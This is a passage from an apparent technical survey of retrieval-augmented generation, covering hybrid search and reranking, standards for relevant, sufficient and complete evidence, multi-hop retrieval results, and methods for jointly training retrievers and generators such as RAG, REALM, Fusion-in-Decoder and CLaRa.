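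Many systems run both kinds of search and merge the two lists. A common method, *reciprocal rank fusion*, scores each passage by summing $1/(60+\text{rank})$ over the lists. A passage in fifth place on both lists gets 0.031, more than one in first place on one list and thirtieth on the other (0.028). Tang and colleagues call such hybrids a robust default because the two methods fail in different cases.

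### Reading the shortlist again

An encoder turns each passage into a vector without using the question. A *reranker* is a slower model that processes the question and a passage together and gives the pair a new score. Running it on millions of passages would take too long, so systems use it on a shortlist.

Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, measured how much reranking helps. They hid sentences in long passages from books and asked questions that depended on them. For example, answering "Which character cannot eat Brandade?" required one sentence saying that a character named Stuart has been vegan for years and another saying that Brandade is a fish dish. The researchers counted how far down each method's ranking they had to go to find the needed lines for every test question. The figures below are for a text of a million characters, divided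 into 5,671 lines.

| Method | Lines to keep, one fact needed | Lines to keep, two facts combined |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 307 | 1,061 |
| Embeddings | 104 | 920 |
| Embeddings, then a reranker | 1 | 149 |

When a question needed only one fact, the reranker always put that fact first, but a system that passes on the usual five or ten chunks would still miss part of the evidence for some questions that need two. BM25 does worst here because the test is designed to avoid shared words between question and evidence, whereas the questions of Weller and colleagues repeat the exact words of the documents. Neither test shows which method is better in general.

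Embedding scores also depend on details irrelevant to the question. Banerjee and colleagues tried ten character names, and for most of them, removing the word "he" from the sentence about Stuart raised its similarity to the question. The change was small, but in a long text a small change can push a line below many others in the ranking.

### Relevant, sufficient and complete

A retriever can do well by one of three standards and badly by another. Evidence is *relevant* if it is on the topic of the question. It is *sufficient* if a reader could answer from it without further facts. It is *complete* if it contains every needed fact. Researchers usually check completeness against a list made by annotators. Here is how the standards apply to the question about Swift, assuming the annotators listed the author and birthplace triples as the needed facts.

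| Evidence | Relevant | Sufficient | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| the publisher and the publication date | yes | no | no |
| the author | yes | no | no |
| the author and Swift's birthplace | yes | yes | yes |
| a sentence from another page, calling Dublin-born Jonathan Swift the author of Gulliver's Travels | yes | yes | no, because it isn't on the list |

Relevance is the easiest standard to meet. *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024) tells annotators to count evidence as relevant if it discusses the same people or places as the claim, even if it can't settle whether the claim is true. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) gives the example question "When was Parasite's director born?" One passage names the director of the film *Parasite*, Bong Joon-ho, and another says that the film won an award in 2019. Both are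 relevant, but an answer also needs a passage with Bong's year of birth.

Chen and colleagues also found that word overlap is a poor measure of sufficiency. They compared pairs in which the same passage answers one question but not another. The share of each question's words found in the passage identified the right question 99% of the time when the other question was about an unrelated topic. This fell to 57%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when annotators had written the other question about the same passage. RINSE, a combination of three small models, ranked the sufficient side of a pair first 84% of the time across six datasets, compared with 78% for a frontier model asked directly. RINSE checks whether the passages cover every part of the question, whether any of them offers an answer, and whether they suffice when read together. The last check is necessary because sufficiency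 is a property of the set of passages, as *SURE-RAG* (2026) also argues. For example, neither the author triple nor the birthplace triple is sufficient alone.

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines evidence as sufficient if it gives a plausible answer to the question, even if that answer is false. Sufficiency can therefore be checked without knowing the right answer, but a page naming Swift as the author and Leicester as his birthplace counts as sufficient even though it gives a wrong answer.

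Completeness has a different weakness, because it depends on the annotators' list, which may omit other evidence that would have done just as well. *More Context, Same Budget* (2026) gives a retriever one point for a question only if it returns the whole official set of evidence, so a result that lacks one item scores the same as an empty one. The two standards can disagree widely. Joren and colleagues used the "answerable" questions from MuSiQue, a dataset of multi-hop questions with 20 text snippets for each. Their grader, Gemini 1.5 Pro, judged the evidence insufficient for 55% of them. It had matched human labels on 93% of 115 other examples, so grading errors alone probably don't explain such a high figure.

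### Why finding everything is hard

Suppose an answer needs three facts and the retriever finds each one, independently, with probability 0.6. Then

$$P(\text{at least one})=1-0.4^3\approx 0.94,\qquad P(\text{all three})=0.6^3\approx 0.22$$

A retriever scores much higher on a test that counts finding any needed fact as a success than on one that requires the full set. If an answer needs three facts, the retriever must find each one about 96.5% of the time to find all three 90% of the time.

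Banerjee and colleagues tested retrieval on MultiHop-RAG, a collection of 609 news articles with 2,255 answerable questions. Each question needs two to four facts from different articles. They cut the articles into 6,296 chunks of 256 tokens and ranked them with an OpenAI embedding model. The top ten chunks contained at least one needed fact for 82% of the questions, but all of them for only 19%. For questions that the dataset calls "inference", the top ten contained all the needed facts for 8%.

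Three language models then had to answer 50 of the questions and cite the lines they relied on. In one condition, the models received the top chunks from the search. In the other, they received about 241,000 characters of full articles, which always included every article with a needed fact, plus 20 others.

| Percentage of 50 questions | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
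| Correct, top 10 chunks | 60 | 48 | 44 |
| Correct, top 200 chunks | 76 | 74 | 66 |
| Correct, needed articles guaranteed | 86 | 82 | 78 |
| Correct and citing every needed line, top 10 chunks | 26 | 22 | 14 |
| Correct and citing every needed line, articles guaranteed | 28 | 8 | 28 |

The gap for GPT-5 between 60% and 86% is 13 questions. It is not a fair comparison of retrieval with long inputs, because the search had to find the evidence among all 609 articles, while the other condition had a much smaller pool that was certain to contain it. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the gap as the combined loss from having to find the right articles and the right passages in them. A test in which the retriever searched only the same small set of articles would separate these two effects, but they left it for later work.

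Missing facts also can't explain every error. For these 50 questions, the top ten chunks held all the needed facts for 28% and the top 200 for 90%, yet GPT-5 was still ten points behind with 200 chunks. That gap is only five questions, so it could be chance, or the chunks may have lost something that the full articles made clear. With ten chunks, GPT-5 answered 60% correctly, so it must have answered at least 16 questions without all the needed facts, by using partial evidence, its memory, passages that the annotators had not listed, or a guess. I therefore read the coverage figures as a limit on how many answers can rest on the full evidence, though more answers than that can be correct.

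Banerjee and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the test with 200 questions and three open-weight models. GLM-5.2 answered 52.5% of the questions correctly from ten chunks and 88.5% when the needed articles were guaranteed. GPT-OSS-120B rose from 41.5% to 54%, and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning from 28.5% to 48%.

Their retriever was simple, without reranking or hybrid search, and a better one can narrow the gap. *QueryFlow* (2026) raised the share of questions with all their supporting documents in the top ten from 62.9% to 70.5% across four collections. It found the full set for 434 questions where an earlier system had not, but missed part of the set for 86 questions where the earlier system had found it all.

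More complete evidence does not necessarily produce better answers. In *Where Did the Evidence Go?* (2026), which tested retrieval from long conversations, a judge model rated 90% of answers at least partly correct when the full evidence was present, and 71% otherwise. But questions whose evidence is easy to find may also be easier to answer. When the researchers improved the selection and had the same model answer the same 108 questions again, the share rated at least partly correct rose only from 75% to 78%, which could be chance.

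A system can also lose evidence after finding it. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), an agent that searched repeatedly found all the reference evidence for 50 of 62 claims in one dataset, but kept all of it for only 42.

### Incomplete citations

In the table above, GPT-5 answered 86% of the questions correctly when it had every needed article, but it both answered correctly and cited all the needed lines for only 28%. The other models had similar or larger gaps. Models often gave the right answer but cited only one of two necessary facts. The true gap may be smaller, because the scoring gives no credit for citing a different line that supports the answer equally well.

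In the books test, GPT-5 cited the line about the character 95% of the time and the line about the food 99% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash almost always cited both. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited the character's line 65% of the time and the food's line only 21%. It may have left out the food's line because it already knew that Brandade contains fish, rather than because it failed to find the line. Even so, without that line, a reader who checks the citation finds only half the support for the answer.

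Asking for citations also affected the accuracy of the answers. On the 50 news questions, with the needed articles guaranteed to be available, Sonnet 4.5's accuracy rose from 68% to 82% and GPT-5's from 82% to 86%, but Gemini 3 Flash's fell from 80% to 78%. Among the open-weight models, GLM-5.2's accuracy barely changed, while GPT-OSS-120B's fell by 21 points and Nemotron's by 27. Having to locate the evidence seems to help some strong models, while weaker ones struggle to find the evidence and answer the question in one reply.

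### Ambiguous questions, old facts and sources that disagree

"Who wrote Gulliver's Travels?" is almost always about the novel, but someone who has just watched the miniseries may be asking about its writer, Simon Moore. Joren and colleagues count evidence for an ambiguous question as sufficient only if it distinguishes the possible meanings and answers each. In their example, the question is "What sport does Mia play?" and the evidence is that Mia from New York plays basketball and Mia from California plays volleyball. Selection becomes harder because each extra meaning requires more facts. Covering both authors of *Gulliver's Travels* and where each came from takes four facts instead of two. If the probability of finding each fact is 0.6, the chance of finding them all drops from 36% to 13%.

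The evidence can also be ambiguous. "Ali lives in Paris" does not establish which country Ali lives in, since there is also a Paris in Texas. A second sentence saying that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille resolves the ambiguity, but a ranking could easily miss it because it doesn't mention a country or living anywhere.

Questions whose answers change over time need a date, but neither BM25 nor an inner product takes dates into account. An article that calls Alex Chriss the chief executive of PayPal matches a question about PayPal's chief executive just as well after he has left the job as before. Cutting the article into chunks can make this worse by separating the sentence from its date. Yang and Wu store each document's date, and when a question mentions time, they can raise the scores of dated passages and make sure that both early and late documents are selected. But they left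 the dates out of the prompts for their final runs, so the model that wrote the answer could tell which passage was newer only if the text itself indicated it.

When sources disagree, a good ranking may return both sides, since a page giving Leicester as Swift's birthplace is as close to the question as one giving Dublin. Joren and colleagues class contradictory evidence as insufficient unless something in it settles the matter. By this definition, the false page alone is sufficient, and adding the true page makes the evidence insufficient. Having both pages is still better, because the system then at least has grounds to look further or decline to answer. To choose between them, it needs information that a similarity score does not contain, such as who wrote each page, when, and from what source. Swift's own note about his birthplace, for example, should outweigh a general belief.

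A source can also disagree with the model's memory. Kochelka and colleagues found that this hardly matters when a model only has to restate false triples. Banerjee and colleagues tested it in question answering by replacing the second hidden sentence with a false one, such as a claim that falafel contains minced lamb. The models were told to answer only from the text. Averaged over all models, correct answers fell from 76% to 69%, and correct answers that cited both lines fell from 50% to 44%. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash were affected least, while Sonnet 4.5 lost about 16 points on correct answers. The effect is clearer than in data-to-text generation, perhaps because the model has to find the false sentence and reason from it. But this tests how well a model follows the text, and as with the wrong date for the Battle of White Mountain, a real user would be better served by a model that doubted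 the false sentence.

### Questions that identify a document indirectly

Researchers often ask about "the Smith paper" without giving its title. The paragraph that answers the question usually doesn't contain Smith's name or the title, so a retriever that scores paragraphs separately has little evidence that it comes from the right paper. Banerjee and colleagues built QASPER-MP to test this by taking questions about natural language processing papers and adding either an author's surname or two or three words from the paper's title to each one.

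Unlike the news test, this one used the same pool of 11 papers in both conditions. Five models either read all the papers or received the three paragraphs closest to the question, and GPT-5 graded their answers as 0, 0.5 or 1. On the 38 questions that had an answer, the models' average scores ranged from 0.59 to 0.70 with the full papers, and from 0.51 to 0.57 with the better of two ways of presenting the paragraphs. Every model did better with the full papers, by 0.05 to 0.13. For three open-weight models tested on 150 answerable questions, the gap was 0.07 to 0.24. Because the pool was the same, this is better evidence than the news test that retrieval itself lowers scores. However, a retriever that passed on ten paragraphs instead of three might have done better.

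The advantage almost disappears when the average includes the 12 questions with no answer in the papers. The models that received only paragraphs replied "Unanswerable" more often, including to 21–40% of the questions that had an answer. That reply was correct for the other 12, so missing evidence improved these models' scores.

Simply putting each paper's title in front of its paragraphs fixes part of the problem. In a harder version of the task, where the retriever had to search about 281 papers, the top ten paragraphs contained the full evidence for 43.5% of 200 questions. When Banerjee and colleagues added the titles before computing the embeddings, the figure rose to 61%. Answer scores rose by 0.10 to 0.13 for four of the five models tested and by 0.03 for the fifth. Titles can't directly help with questions that give only a surname, so adding the authors' names might help further.

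The scores stayed 0.04 to 0.15 below those of models that read the 11 papers in full. Banerjee and colleagues attribute the rest of the gap to the loss of surrounding text, such as definitions. That may explain part of it, but 39% of the questions still lacked some evidence, while the 11 papers always included the right paper.

### Reading everything instead

Some models can take in a million characters or more, so for a small collection a system can skip retrieval and give the model all the documents. The model selects the facts as it reads, which removes some of the limits of ranking. Weller and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro all 46 documents of their small test and all 1,000 questions in a single prompt, and it found the right documents for every question. The best embedding model ranked fewer than 60% of them in its top two. A model that reads the documents and the question together can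 connect Swift's birthplace with the author of the book, because both facts are in its input.

How well this works depends on what else is in the text. Banerjee and colleagues hid two facts among tens of thousands of unrelated sentences, and GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash combined them correctly at least 98% of the time, even at a million characters. Results varied more in the books test, where the question and the evidence share few words. At a million characters, with citations required, Gemini 3 Flash answered 94% of two-step questions correctly, GPT-5 88% and the older GPT-4.1 69%. Each model had only 16 cases at each length, so one answer changes a score by about six points. All three models did better on one-step questions.

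Banerjee and colleagues also compared retrieved lines with ordinary book text of about the same length, both containing the necessary facts. GPT-5 did about equally well with either. GPT-4o did better with the retrieved lines at four of five lengths, by up to 31 points, while GPT-4.1 did worse with them at all five, by 9 to 34 points. Retrieved lines are those most similar to the question, so the irrelevant ones may be more misleading than random text, and they also lack their surrounding sentences. When a reranker reordered the same retrieved lines to put the best ones first, accuracy rose in 15 of 20 comparisons and fell in two, though each comparison had only eight questions.

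A model cannot read everything in a large collection, so it still needs a retriever to choose what it reads, although the retriever can pass on whole documents instead of fragments. The 609 news articles already come to 1.2 million tokens, and the copy of Wikipedia that Lewis and colleagues searched in 2020 has about 2.1 billion words. Wrong answers are also harder to explain when the model selects facts while reading, because an engineer looking for the missing fact has only the model's citations to check, instead of a retriever's ranked list. When GPT-5 was given the needed news articles, its citations included every needed line for 36% of the questions.

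## Training selection and writing together

A retriever that ranks passages by closeness to the question gets no feedback on whether they led to a correct answer. Since 2015, researchers have tried to supply that feedback by training the parts that select passages and write answers together. This lets a system learn which passages help without people labeling them. Joint training has done less to improve the answers. In a direct comparison from 2025, training the two parts separately worked about as well.

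### Three meanings of "joint"

"Joint" can refer to the training, the calculation or the network. A system has a *shared objective* if one score, computed from the answer, adjusts both the part that selects and the part that writes. It has a *shared probability model* if it weighs several possible selections instead of committing to one. The probability of an answer $a$ is then a sum over selections $S$:

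$$p(a\mid q)=\sum_{S}p(S\mid q)\,p(a\mid q,S)$$

It has a *shared network* if the same weights select and write.

These properties can occur separately. A pipeline that keeps only five passages has no shared probability model, but engineers can train both of its parts on one objective. A language model that reads every document in a small collection selects and writes in one network, whether or not it was trained with a retriever.

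### A switch between words and facts

In *Neural Generative Question Answering* (2015), Yin, Jiang and colleagues built an early joint system called GENQA. They matched questions and answers from Chinese forums against 11 million triples from Chinese encyclopedia sites, which gave about 720,000 examples. They estimated that 80% of these had the right triple.

Given a question, GENQA collects the triples whose subject appears in it, at most a few hundred, and gives each a score $m_k$ for how well it matches. It then turns the scores into probabilities:

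$$r_k=\frac{e^{m_k}}{\sum_j e^{m_j}}$$

The system writes the answer word by word. At each word, a switch sets the probability $g_t$ that the word should come from a triple instead of the ordinary vocabulary:

$$p(y_t)=(1-g_t)\,p_{\text{lang}}(y_t)+g_t\,r(y_t)$$

Here $p_{\text{lang}}(y_t)$ is the language part's probability for the word $y_t$, and $r(y_t)$ is the probability of the triple whose object is $y_t$. If $g_t$ is 0.8 and the triple naming Swift as the author has probability 0.9, "Swift" gets 0.72 from the knowledge part.

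Training raises the probability of the recorded answers. Since that probability depends on the match scores, the switch and the wording, training adjusts all three. GENQA's parts therefore share an objective and a probability model. They also use the same encoding of the question but are otherwise separate.

Yin and colleagues compared five systems on about 300 questions whose triples did not occur in the training data.

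| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Neural dialogue model without the knowledge base | 19% |
| Word search over the triples | 36% |
| Embedding matching, which returns a triple | 45% |
| GENQA with a simple matching formula | 47% |
| GENQA with a neural network for matching | 52% |

The knowledge base clearly helps, but joint training may have contributed little. GENQA with the simple formula beat embedding matching by two points, or about six questions. The other five points came from a stronger matching network, which a system without joint training could presumably have used too.

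About 8% of GENQA's correct answers had unsuitable or false words around the fact. When asked who wrote *Gulliver's Travels*, GENQA replied "The French writer, Swift." It had found the right triple, which did not mention France. In the formula, the language part uses only the question and the words already written, so it can produce "French writer" before it receives any information about Swift. A strict grader would reject such answers, lowering the share of correct answers from 52% to about 48%.

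GENQA also put wrong facts into suitable wording. When asked for the release date of a *Shrek* film, it wrote "Release date: DreamWorks Pictures."

### Averaging over passages

Lewis and colleagues applied the same idea to passages of text. Their system gives each of the top $k$ passages $z$ a weight $p(z\mid q)$, based on its inner product with the question. The generator reads the question with one passage at a time, and the system averages the resulting predictions. One version, RAG-Sequence, assumes that a single passage lies behind the whole answer:

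$$p_{\text{Sequence}}(y\mid q)\approx\sum_{z}p(z\mid q)\prod_i p(y_i\mid q,z,y_{<i})$$

The other, RAG-Token, averages afresh at every word:

$$p_{\text{Token}}(y\mid q)\approx\prod_i\sum_{z}p(z\mid q)\,p(y_i\mid q,z,y_{<i})$$

Suppose the question is who wrote *Gulliver's Travels* and where he was from, and the retriever returns two passages. One names Swift as the author. The other says that Jonathan Swift was born in Dublin but does not mention the book. To keep the sums short, take the answer to be just the two words "Swift" and "Dublin", with these made-up probabilities:

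| | Author passage (weight 0.6) | Birthplace passage (weight 0.4) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Swift" | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.58 |
| "Dublin" | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.42 |
| Both words | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

RAG-Sequence multiplies the word probabilities within each passage and then averages the results, which gives 0.09. The score is low because neither passage makes both words likely. RAG-Token averages each word's probability across the passages and then multiplies, which gives 0.58 × 0.42, or about 0.24. It can take "Swift" from one passage and "Dublin" from the other, as this question requires.

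The same arithmetic can combine facts from different passages into a false answer. If the second passage instead said that Lemuel Gulliver came from Nottinghamshire, and the probabilities stayed the same, "Swift, Nottinghamshire" would also get 0.24, because the formula does not check that both passages concern the same person. When the generator predicts the second word, it already has "Swift" in its input and may give "Nottinghamshire" a lower probability for that reason. But it never has both passages in its input at once, so it cannot compare them.

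On Natural Questions, where most answers are a few words long, the two versions did about equally well. RAG-Sequence answered 44.5% of the questions correctly, and RAG-Token answered 44.1%. RAG-Token was better at writing quiz clues, which often contain two separate facts. Its clue for "Hemingway", for example, named two novels that came from different passages.

### How an answer changes a passage's score

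In both versions, training on an answer also changes the retriever. The derivation below uses RAG-Sequence. Let $f_z$ be the score of passage $z$, so that $p(z\mid q)=e^{f_z}/\sum_{z'}e^{f_{z'}}$. Raising $f_z$ makes $z$ more probable and every other passage less probable:

$$\frac{\partial p(z'\mid q)}{\partial f_z}=p(z'\mid q)\,\big(\mathbb{1}[z'=z]-p(z\mid q)\big)$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[z'=z]$ is 1 if the two passages are the same and 0 otherwise. The probability of the reference answer is $p(y\mid q)=\sum_{z'}p(z'\mid q)\,p(y\mid q,z')$, so

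$$\frac{\partial p(y\mid q)}{\partial f_z}=p(z\mid q)\,\big(p(y\mid q,z)-p(y\mid q)\big)$$

Training maximises the logarithm of $p(y\mid q)$. Dividing by $p(y\mid q)$ gives the derivative of that logarithm, and Bayes' theorem simplifies the result:

$$\frac{\partial\log p(y\mid q)}{\partial f_z}=\frac{p(z\mid q)\,p(y\mid q,z)}{p(y\mid q)}-p(z\mid q)=p(z\mid q,y)-p(z\mid q)$$

The learning signal for a passage is its *posterior* probability, which takes the answer into account, minus its *prior* probability, which does not. *REALM* (Guu, Lee and colleagues, 2020) gives an equivalent formula. Training raises a passage's score if the passage makes the reference answer more likely than the average passage does.

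If the reference answer is just "Swift", the author passage has a posterior of 0.54/0.58, or 0.93. Subtracting its prior of 0.6 gives a signal of +0.33, and the birthplace passage gets −0.33. The training data doesn't need to label the correct passage.

The signal is less useful when an answer needs both passages. For "Swift, Dublin", RAG-Sequence gives each passage a posterior equal to its prior, because the full answer is equally unlikely given either one, so both signals are zero and the retriever learns nothing from the example. RAG-Token adds the signals from the two words. The author passage gets +0.33 from "Swift" and −0.46 from "Dublin", so its score falls slightly and the two weights move closer together, which is sensible because the answer needs both passages.

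A passage can also have a high posterior without supporting the answer. For example, a passage that mentions Dublin for some other reason can make the word "Dublin" more likely and so receive a higher score. A passage outside the top $k$ receives no training signal, however useful it might have been.

### Learning to retrieve from hidden words

Guu and colleagues used this signal to train a retriever before giving it any questions. Their system, REALM, takes a sentence, hides a name or date, retrieves passages from Wikipedia, and predicts the missing words. In one example, "Fermat" is hidden in a sentence about how a triangle can be constructed with a ruler and compass because 3 is a Fermat prime. BERT, a similar model without retrieval, gave "Fermat" a probability of about one in a hundred trillion. REALM retrieved a passage that calls 257 a Fermat prime, and gave the word a probability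 of 0.129.

Training changes the encoder, so the stored vectors of the 13 million passages go out of date. Guu and colleagues recomputed them about every 500 training steps while training continued. When they did this 30 times less often, accuracy on their development questions fell from 38.2% to 28.7%, below the 31.3% of ORQA, an earlier system that skips this kind of pre-training.

Training can also fail at the start. If the first passages retrieved are irrelevant, the model learns to ignore them. The retriever then gets no useful signal and keeps returning irrelevant passages. To avoid this, the researchers first trained the retriever on an easier task, finding the document that a given sentence came from.

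After further training on questions, REALM answered 40.4% of the Natural Questions test questions correctly. ORQA, with the same training on questions, reached 33.3%, and the 11-billion-weight version of the model T5, which has no retrieval, reached 34.5%. Most of the improvement seems to have come from the retriever. REALM's retriever with ORQA's starting weights for the reading part scored 37.4% on the development questions, 0.8 points below the full system. ORQA's retriever with REALM's starting weights for the reading part scored 35.3%.

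REALM's retriever and reader share an objective and a probability model but are separate networks. REALM writes almost no text of its own, because it answers questions by copying a phrase from a passage.

Lewis and colleagues simplified the training by keeping the passage vectors fixed and adjusting only the question encoder and the generator. RAG-Sequence's accuracy on the Natural Questions development set was 44.0% with this training, compared with 41.2% when the retriever was left unchanged. The gain may be modest because the retriever had already learned from labelled passages for the same dataset.

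Because the knowledge stays outside the weights, engineers can replace it without retraining the model. Lewis and colleagues listed 82 political offices that changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018 and asked the system who held each one. With the Wikipedia copy from the matching year, the system named 70% of the 2016 leaders and 68% of the 2018 leaders correctly. With the wrong year's copy, it named at most 12% correctly.

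Joint training did not work for every task. In early experiments on writing stories, the retriever learned to return the same documents for every input, and the generator learned to ignore them. Lewis and colleagues suggest that stories depend less on particular facts, or that long texts give the retriever a weaker signal.

### Reading many passages at once

*Leveraging Passage Retrieval with Generative Models for Open Domain Question Answering* (Izacard and Grave, 2020) introduced Fusion-in-Decoder, which changed how the generator processes passages. Its generator has an encoder, which turns text into vectors, and a decoder, which writes the answer from them. The encoder processes the question with each of 100 passages separately. The decoder then uses the vectors of all the passages together, so it can use the passage about the book's author to identify whose birthplace is needed. Encoding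 the passages separately also reduces computation. Doubling the number of passages doubles the work of encoding them, whereas it would roughly quadruple the work if they were encoded as one long text.

Fusion-in-Decoder correctly answered 51.4% of the Natural Questions test questions, seven points more than RAG-Sequence. Raising the number of passages it used from 10 to 100 added 3.5 points on this dataset and 6 on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions. Most systems that copy their answer from a passage stopped improving at 10 to 20 passages.

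Fusion-in-Decoder is joint only in that a single network weighs the retrieved passages and writes the answer. Izacard and Grave did not train the retriever with that network, so the two have no shared objective. Fusion-in-Decoder still outperformed RAG, which suggests that reading many passages together helped more than training the retriever and generator together. The comparison is confounded, though, because the two systems used different pre-trained models and different numbers of passages.

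Later systems trained the retriever too. *FiD-KD*, described in *Learning from models beyond fine-tuning* (2023), uses the reading model's attention to each passage as a sign of how useful that passage is. *Atlas*, like REALM, treats the choice of documents as an unknown and averages over it. According to *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026), Atlas did well with only a few training examples, and engineers could update its document collection without changing the generator.

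### Writing the choice before the reply

In *knowledge-grounded dialogue*, a system chats with a user and bases its replies on supplied texts. The right knowledge to select is less clear than in question answering. For example, if the user says Budweiser tastes terrible and asks whether the system has ever had it, the reply could mention where the beer is brewed or what kind of lager it is.

Sun, Ren and Ren (2023), in *Generative Knowledge Selection for Knowledge-Grounded Dialogues*, built GenKS, which numbers the sentences of a Wikipedia passage and gives them to BART along with the conversation. BART selects a sentence by writing its number, then writes the reply. Sun and colleagues trained the number and the reply as a single sequence, so selection and writing share an objective and a network. GenKS picks one sentence instead of averaging over several. BART makes only part of the selection,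 because a smaller model first chooses the passage, and that model picks the right one only about three times in four.

Reading the sentences together helps because many of them are unclear alone. For example, one sentence in a passage about the actress Hedy Lamarr begins "This work led to their", and a classifier given only that sentence can't determine whose work it was.

On Wizard of Wikipedia, a collection of conversations, GenKS chose the same sentence as the human speaker 34.2% of the time on familiar topics and 36.6% on new ones. A version of BART that classified each sentence separately did so about 30% of the time on both. These figures understate how often GenKS chose a suitable sentence. On a dataset of conversations about films, its accuracy rose from 37.9% to 46.8% when graders accepted more than one sentence as correct.

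Sun and colleagues also tested whether writing the number first matters. They measured the word overlap between each reply and the sentence the human speaker had used.

| Version of GenKS, familiar topics | Overlap (F1) |
|---|---|
| Writes the reply without a number | 23.2 |
| Writes its own number, then the reply | 29.5 |
| Gets the human speaker's number, then writes the reply | 74.2 |

The model evidently follows the number it is given, so most of the low overlap in normal use comes from choosing a different sentence. This strongly suggests that selecting was harder than writing here, although a different choice may still have made a good reply.

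The number is in effect a content plan with one item. A longer answer needs several facts in a sensible order, and a system can write that plan $\pi$ before the text:

$$p(a,\pi\mid q,S)=p(\pi\mid q,S)\,p(a\mid q,S,\pi)$$

For the question about Swift, the plan would list the author triple and then the birthplace triple. Writing the answer from this plan is ordinary data-to-text generation. Djeddal and colleagues used intermediate plans this way for questions that need long, structured answers, and found them effective compared with a model that wrote the text directly.

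A plan lets an engineer see whether a missing fact was lost in selection or in writing. But it can make the answer worse if the writing step has to follow a bad selection, as in the FeTaQA pipeline that picked too few table cells.

### Why most generators stay frozen

RAG-style joint training requires access to the generator's weights. The companies behind many of the strongest models don't release the weights and offer only an interface that takes and returns text. Tang and colleagues now define retrieval-augmented generation as combining outside knowledge with a *frozen* language model, whose weights stay unchanged. They add that even when the weights are available, training is expensive and can damage abilities the model already had. Putting passages in the prompt avoids these problems and works with any model that can read a long enough prompt.

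Training also remains difficult. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that engineers must keep refreshing the stored vectors, that only the top few documents provide a training signal, and that training is unstable unless the retriever is already good. Guu and colleagues had to deal with all three problems in 2020.

A frozen generator can still help train a retriever. In the derivation above, the signal for a passage depends on the generator only through $p(y\mid q,z)$, the probability of the reference answer given that passage, which engineers can measure without changing the generator. REPLUG, another system that *Learning from models beyond fine-tuning* describes, uses a frozen model's predictions to train the retriever in this way. This requires an interface that returns probabilities, not just text.

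### Joint and separate training compared

Models with public weights make full joint training possible again. In *A Comparison of Independent and Joint Fine-tuning Strategies for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Lawton, Samuel and colleagues (2025) tested whether it is worth the extra effort. They combined two retrievers with two generators of 7 to 8 billion weights and trained each of the four pairs in several ways. The systems searched 29.9 million passages from Wikipedia and gave the top five to the generator. The test questions came from HotPotQA, where answering requires combining several facts (multi-hop questions), and PopQA, where it requires only one. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference exactly.

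| Training | HotPotQA: correct answers | HotPotQA: relevant passages found | PopQA: correct answers | PopQA: relevant passages found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.3% | 19.1% | 12.6% | 17.4% |
| Retriever only | 11.1% | 21.4% | 18.2% | 30.8% |
| Generator only | 28.4% | 19.1% | 32.1% | 17.4% |
| Both, separately | 29.3% | 21.4% | 40.6% | 30.8% |
| Both, as RAG-Sequence | 29.1% | 24.0% | 41.4% | 32.8% |
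| Both, as RAG-Token | 29.5% | 24.3% | 41.6% | 33.1% |

Joint training raised recall of relevant passages by two to three points over separate training, but improved the answers by at most one point. Training the generator alone accounts for most of the gain on HotPotQA. Part of that gain probably comes from the form of the answers, since a model that has learned to give short answers will match the reference more often.

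Separate training was also quicker, taking about 27 hours on HotPotQA compared with 49 for joint training. But it requires examples with the right passages labelled to train the retriever. Joint training needs only questions and answers, so it is useful when no labelled passages are available.

The comparison may slightly favour either method. Lawton and colleagues did not search for the best training settings for the joint method, because trying every combination would have taken too much computation. They also trained the separate retriever in small batches, which may have worsened its results. They tested simple systems that search once and do not rerank.

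### Passing the error signal through the selection

Newer systems differ in how they use the answer's success or failure to train the selector. *The Virtuous Cycle* (2026) distinguishes systems that pass the generator's error signal back through the selection step from those that make a discrete choice of documents and train the selector indirectly.

*CLaRa* (He, Bai and colleagues, 2025) passes the training signal from the generator back to the selection step. A compressor first turns each document into a short series of vectors, which then stay fixed. A question encoder turns the question into the same kind of vectors, the system picks the closest documents from 20 candidates, and the generator reads their vectors instead of their text. The compressor, question encoder and generator are small sets of extra weights added to one base model, so CLaRa comes close to having a shared network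 as well as a shared objective.

Picking the top documents normally blocks the signal. A tiny change in a score usually leaves the choice as it was, so the error in the answer does not indicate which way the score should move. CLaRa gets round this with a *straight-through estimator*:

$$Z=Z_{\text{hard}}+\big(Z_{\text{soft}}-\text{sg}(Z_{\text{soft}})\big)$$

$Z_{\text{hard}}$ is 1 for the chosen document and 0 for the others, while $Z_{\text{soft}}$ gives every document a weight that varies smoothly with its score. The function sg leaves a value unchanged but makes it a constant for training purposes. When the system answers, the two soft terms cancel, and the generator receives only the chosen document. When the program computes how to adjust the model's parameters, the subtracted term is constant, so the training signal reaches the scores through the other soft term.

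He et al. tested a question about a football season played by the nephew of Ivory Lee Brown. When they decoded the question's vectors into words, they found "NFL" and "Oklahoma", which appear in the document about the nephew, Adrian Peterson, but not in the question. The encoder seems to have learned to add clues that help find the second document needed for a multi-hop question.

CLaRa also ranked documents better than a standard reranker on HotPotQA. When the candidates always included the labelled documents, its top five contained 96.2% of them, compared with 85.9% for the reranker.

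The answers improved less consistently. The best version of CLaRa, which shortens documents to a sixteenth of their length, averaged 40.3 for word overlap with the reference answers across four datasets. An untrained system reading full text scored 36.8, and DRO, an earlier jointly trained system that also reads full text, scored 42.0. CLaRa matched the reference answers exactly 31.7% of the time, less often than the untrained system (32.6%) or DRO (36.6%). These averages don't support the general claim by He and colleagues that CLaRa outperforms text-based systems, but they show that it can come close to DRO on word overlap while reading much less.

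CLaRa's joint training starts only after another retriever has found the 20 candidate documents. When He and colleagues added the labelled documents to the candidates, the same version's average overlap rose from 40.3 to 58.5. Much of the shortfall therefore came from the initial search, which CLaRa does not train.

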